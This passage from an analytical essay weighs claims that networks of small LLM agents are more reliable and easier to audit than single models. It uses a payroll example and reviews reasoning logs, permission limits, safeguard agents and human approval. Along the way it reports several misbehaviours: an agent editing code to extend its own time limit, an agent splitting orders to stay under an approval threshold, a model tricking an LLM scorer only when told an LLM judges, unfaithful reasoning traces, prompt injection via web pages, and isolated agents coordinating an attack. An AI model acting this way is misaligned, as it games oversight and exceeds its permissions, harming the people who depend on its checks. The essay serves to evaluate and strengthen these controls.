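Cognizant drew much broader conclusions from the experiment. Its *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) proposes millions of small agents working across hospitals, factories and government systems. Its *Beyond big models the future of AI is collaborative* uses the result to promote multi-agent systems for businesses in general.

But the experiment left out much of what makes business processes hard. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance. They knew the correct move at every step, so they could measure p before paying for the full run. Correct answers to the same step were also identical, which made votes easy to count. Two good replies to a grieving employee would use different words, and a company would need another model to judge whether they meant the same thing. Meyerson and colleagues suggest doing this, but that model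 could also make mistakes.

The researchers answered two objections to using the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The first was that ordinary code can solve it. They replied that they wanted to test how far LLMs can carry out a long series of steps, not to find a solution. The second was that most real work tolerates a few errors. They replied that some safety-critical systems do not, and that aiming for zero errors exposes problems researchers might otherwise miss. Both are fair defenses of Hanoi as a test, but they do not make the result a good estimate of how MAKER would perform on work with unclear instructions.

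The first objection counts against one of their claims. They describe the result as a "multi-agent advantage", a solution that a single-agent system cannot reach. This is true only if the single agent has no tools. An agent as Hodjat defines it can run code, and could solve the puzzle with a short program. This also weakens his energy argument, since running such a program takes far less computing than three million model calls.

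Meyerson and colleagues acknowledged that MAKER only executes a known plan, and they ran a preliminary test in which it had to find its own. The agents all used gpt-4.1-mini. Some split a multiplication problem into simpler parts, others solved the parts, and others voted on how to split the problem and combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This test went further than Hanoi because nobody supplied the steps, but multiplication still has one exact answer and a well-known way to divide it up.

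Theoretical work supports the general idea, with a similar condition. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that repeatedly splitting a problem stays reliable at any depth only if there is a useful check at each point. Without checks, ten rounds of splitting each part in two would almost certainly fail, even if every solution and every recombination were 99% reliable. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents MAKER as a large-scale example of its own theory but calls the match structural. That theory concerns checks that never approve a wrong answer, but a vote can approve one.

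### How far single models now get

Hodjat's claim that LLMs fail after a couple of hundred steps fits the models Apple tested in early 2025, but it was soon out of date. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one response with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. They also showed that small improvements in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks. At 99.99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 7,000 steps without an error, ten times as many as at 99.9%. To have an even chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle without voting, a model would need an error rate of no more than about one in 1.5 million moves.

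More recent figures come from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities by how long the same tasks take people. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These tasks are much more varied than Hanoi, and a model that keeps its history can detect a mistake and go back, which a microagent cannot do.

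The standard is also much lower than zero errors. METR's earlier plot, as Sinha and colleagues describe it, showed the task length at which a model succeeded half the time. A company could not accept that rate for payroll, so better single models would still need checking, but they do weaken the claim that long tasks must be split into tiny steps.

Microagents would not obviously help with tasks where the best models remain weak. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such work is hard to split into steps with clear right answers, so having agents vote on each step would help little.

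### Tiny steps and job roles

The paper also conflicts with Hodjat's usual advice. Meyerson and colleagues recommend against giving agents "human-level roles". They favor tiny "micro-roles", which they say make better use of the machine-like nature of LLMs. Hodjat co-authored the paper the same year his World Economic Forum article compared agents to a software team.

The two designs can work together. Meyerson and Qiu criticize human roles, but they also calculated that sending each request to a small specialist model could be much cheaper than using one large model for everything. A payroll agent could interpret an employee's request and then hand a fixed calculation to microagents, although ordinary payroll software would usually be a better choice for the calculation.

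MAKER was reliable because many calls answered the same narrow question and a program compared their answers. In a role-based network, the payroll, benefits and legal agents answer different questions, so they cannot outvote each other's mistakes. To get MAKER's protection, a company would have to run several copies of each agent and find a reliable way to compare what they write. The million-step run did not test either.

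## Whether many agents are easier to audit and control

Hodjat also claims that a company can audit and control a network of agents more easily than one large model. A network that makes as many mistakes as a single agent could still be the better choice if staff can catch its mistakes in time. Hodjat has proposed several controls for this purpose, though some work equally well on a single agent.

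Suppose the bereaved employee asks for their salary to be paid into a new account, because the old one was a joint account with their spouse. The request is routine, but a thief with the employee's password could send the same message. The top agent passes the request to the payroll agent, which can change bank details. The company wants someone in the payroll office to approve the change before the agent makes it.

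### Reasoning logs

Hodjat told Tech Brew that each agent can keep a "reasoning log". Ordinary software records which functions it called. A reasoning log would also record how the agent interpreted the request, what it planned to do and why it changed course. For the payroll change, it might show that the agent treated a matching name as proof of identity. A manager who wants stronger proof could then change the agent's instructions.

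Companies want this kind of record. Executives at a Fortune conference in June 2026 put accountability at the top of their priorities. Oreskovic (2026) explained accountability as the ability to follow and retrace an AI system's steps.

Hodjat's case assumes that an LLM writes out its reasoning and then acts on it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which plausible written reasoning left out or misrepresented what had driven the answer. The payroll agent might likewise write that the name matched when something else in the message had driven its decision. Li, Ma and colleagues also ran a test in which they added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions. An AI monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer,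 so the test did not show that reading the reasoning helped.

But Hodjat claims only that the workflow becomes transparent, not the LLM, and this narrower claim holds up better. The payroll agent acts on the top agent's message, so that message reliably records what it was told, even if the stated reasons are unreliable. A single agent's log would show its tool calls but might have no equally reliable record of the steps between them.

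More records do not always make it easier to assign blame, because reasonable definitions of blame can point to different agents in the same log. Suppose the employee wanted the change to start next month, but the top agent left out the date, the payroll agent did not ask for one, and a checking agent approved the change. Any of the three could have prevented the mistake. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the convention of blaming the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed, which here is the top agent's. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the first step after which failure was inevitable, which here is the checking agent's approval.

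Existing methods for finding the decisive error in a log do worse when the log is long, according to *DCFA* (2026). *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) adds that an early mistake can spread from agent to agent until its origin is hard to trace.

Detailed logs also create a privacy problem. *You cannot send an AI agent to jail* (redasadki.me, 2026) quotes a Vanguard researcher who said that the logs needed for an audit can expose the information a company wants to protect. The payroll log would contain a bank account number and news of a death. The company could mask such details, but auditors would then have less to check.

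### Limits on data and tools

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues advise companies to control what an agent can do rather than what it thinks. Employers already manage staff this way, since they cannot inspect an employee's thoughts but can decide who may authorize a payment.

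A role-based network suits this advice. Only the payroll agent needs permission to change bank details, and the legal agent may need only to read policies and search the web. A single agent doing both jobs would have both sets of permissions, so it might follow instructions an attacker had planted on a web page and redirect a salary. The legal agent could read the same page but could not change the bank details directly.

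It could still pass the planted instructions to the payroll agent. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem with private data, which can reach the wrong department even when every access rule works. An HR agent with permission to read a medical file might mention its contents in a message to an agent without that permission. Hodjat, writing in VentureBeat, advised against passing an agent's whole context down the chain because it can overload and confuse the next agent. Passing less context would also reduce leaks, but a company would still need to check what its agents tell each other.

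A company can also limit the access of a single agent. *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026), from the accountancy body ICAEW, recommends limited data and system access, testing and human involvement as safeguards for AI agents generally. But with several agents, a company can divide the permissions more finely.

### Testing and replacing agents separately

Every agent in Hodjat's network understands ordinary language, so testers can test any one of them separately. They could send the payroll agent hundreds of bank-change requests, some of them fraudulent. If it did badly, the company could replace it, and the new agent should still understand the other agents' messages.

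But agents that pass their own tests can still fail together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, using two copies of GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned one on US driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. When the two shared a simulated road, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs. Copies without the fine-tuning blocked it in only two. The models are old and the simulation was simple, but the result is a problem for Hodjat's argument because specialization caused the failures.

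A payroll network could fail in the same way. A new payroll agent might treat "effective May 1" as the date of the first payment to the new account, while the HR agent uses it for the date the records change, and each agent could still pass its own tests.

Hodjat's 2025 post for Cognizant also recommends testing agents inside a sandboxed copy of the larger system before they go live. PwC's *Validating multi-agent AI systems* (2025) suggests a similar process. Testers check each agent and then the assembled system, and the company gives each agent and the system separate version numbers. Anyone who reuses an agent elsewhere has to assess its risks again. The company can therefore replace the payroll agent without rebuilding the network, but should expect to retest the whole network each time.

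### Safeguard agents

A safeguard agent watches another agent and stops or reports risky behavior. In Hodjat's design, a company can require the payroll agent to get its safeguard agent's approval before making any bank change. This helps only if the safeguard agent detects something the payroll agent missed.

Shared blind spots weaken this kind of check, as they weaken voting. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that agreement between agents built on similar models can look like confirmation when they are all wrong. A forged bank letter that fools the payroll agent may well fool the safeguard agent too.

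Using another developer's model does not guarantee a good check. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge security analyses written by three models from other developers. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, and it used "partially correct" more than twice as often as human reviewers did. Under stricter instructions, the jury accepted almost nothing. Two human experts agreed moderately well on the same analyses, so better judgments were possible.

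An agent might also manipulate its overseer. Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on texts describing how certain phrases can trick LLMs, then asked it to write movie reviews that would score as highly as possible out of 10. When told that an LLM would score the reviews, the model used the trick successfully about 4% of the time and received a score of 1,000. It never tried the trick when told that the scorer was human. Because the training texts described the trick, the experiment shows that such manipulation is possible but not how common it would be.

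Gradient Institute recommends adding human review, rule-based checks and judges with different training. For the payroll change, a simple program could check whether several employees had asked to be paid into the same new account. It would catch that kind of fraud even if both agents accepted each request.

Hodjat has also suggested that regulators could require companies to use third-party agents for critical and risky operations. A payroll provider, for instance, might need approval from an outside firm's agent before changing thousands of accounts at once. The provider could not weaken that check to save time or money. But the outside firm might build its agent on the same model as the provider's, and the two agents would then tend to make the same mistakes despite having different owners. A regulator would have to set standards for the checks themselves, which Hodjat's brief proposal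 does not cover.

### Fixed rules and human approval

In VentureBeat, Hodjat described two ways to make an agent ask for permission. A company can write the rule into the agent's instructions or, for more critical work, enforce it with ordinary code outside the agent. Code is much safer, because an LLM may ignore an instruction. Reid and colleagues report that when experiments run by The AI Scientist, an agent that does its own research, exceeded a time limit, the agent sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The payroll software should therefore refuse any bank change that lacks a recorded approval, whatever the payroll agent writes.

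Agents can also obey a rule while defeating its purpose. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, one agent has to keep goods in stock while another saves cash by requiring approval for large orders. The first agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999, just below the approval threshold. A rule about total spending would stop this, but someone would have to anticipate the problem. Reid and colleagues suggest simulating several months of purchases to find such problems early.

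Hodjat recommends two further controls to limit the damage when a rule fails. A "disengage button" stops all the agents and switches critical work to a predictable fallback, so salaries still go out. An agent can also write a work order for a person to carry out instead of acting itself. This may be the best arrangement for bank changes, since the payroll agent would save staff the paperwork but a person would make the change.

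Hodjat treats human approval as the essential control because he expects humans to remain "the sole bearers of responsibility" for the foreseeable future. In the payroll office, an employee could confirm the new account by calling the bereaved colleague on the number already on file.

This control weakens as people come to trust a system that is usually right. After 500 genuine requests, the payroll employee may approve the next one without calling. Reid and colleagues also warn that supervisors can lose the skills they need to spot a mistake. A company can reduce both risks by asking for approval only when it matters and by requiring evidence that doesn't come from the agents, such as the phone call.

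Hodjat's principle also leaves open which human is responsible. If the salary goes to a thief, those responsible might include the person who approved the change, the manager in charge of the payroll agent and the vendor that built it. Hammond and colleagues warn that responsibility can become diffuse when several systems contribute to a decision, and that perhaps nobody is legally liable if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it. Where several parties are liable, existing law sometimes lets the victim recover the full loss from any one of them. A company can make responsibility clearer by naming an owner for each agent and recording who approved each action, but this becomes harder as the company connects more agents from outside vendors.

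### Whether smaller steps are safer

The MAKER paper makes a separate safety argument for very small steps. Meyerson and colleagues reason that a microagent with one narrow task needs little information and can affect very little, so it is easier to sandbox and audit. Running several agents independently on each step gives them less chance to collude. Small models can also do most of the work, which avoids some of the harmful behavior that may arise in more powerful models. In the payroll example, one microagent might copy the account number and another might compare the employee's name with the staff record, but neither could redirect a salary alone.

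The error-free million-step experiment did not test any of these claims about auditing and control. Its microagents moved disks in a puzzle, with no tools, no private data and nothing to gain from colluding. The argument about limited access is still sound in principle.

Dividing work into narrow steps can also hide its purpose. A microagent that copies an account number has no information showing that the whole request is fraudulent. Hammond and colleagues point out that someone could split a cyberattack into steps and give them to different models, each of which would receive only its own part. They also raise the more speculative possibility that many narrow systems could together develop harmful goals or abilities that none has alone. Someone therefore has to monitor the whole process. MAKER has an advantage here because ordinary code connects its steps, and people can inspect that code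 more easily than an LLM.

The limits on communication also have to work in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined a coordinated attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident is a reason to distrust large numbers and assumed isolation as safeguards. It does not count against strict limits on what each agent can do, because these were general-purpose models working on long tasks, not narrow microagents.
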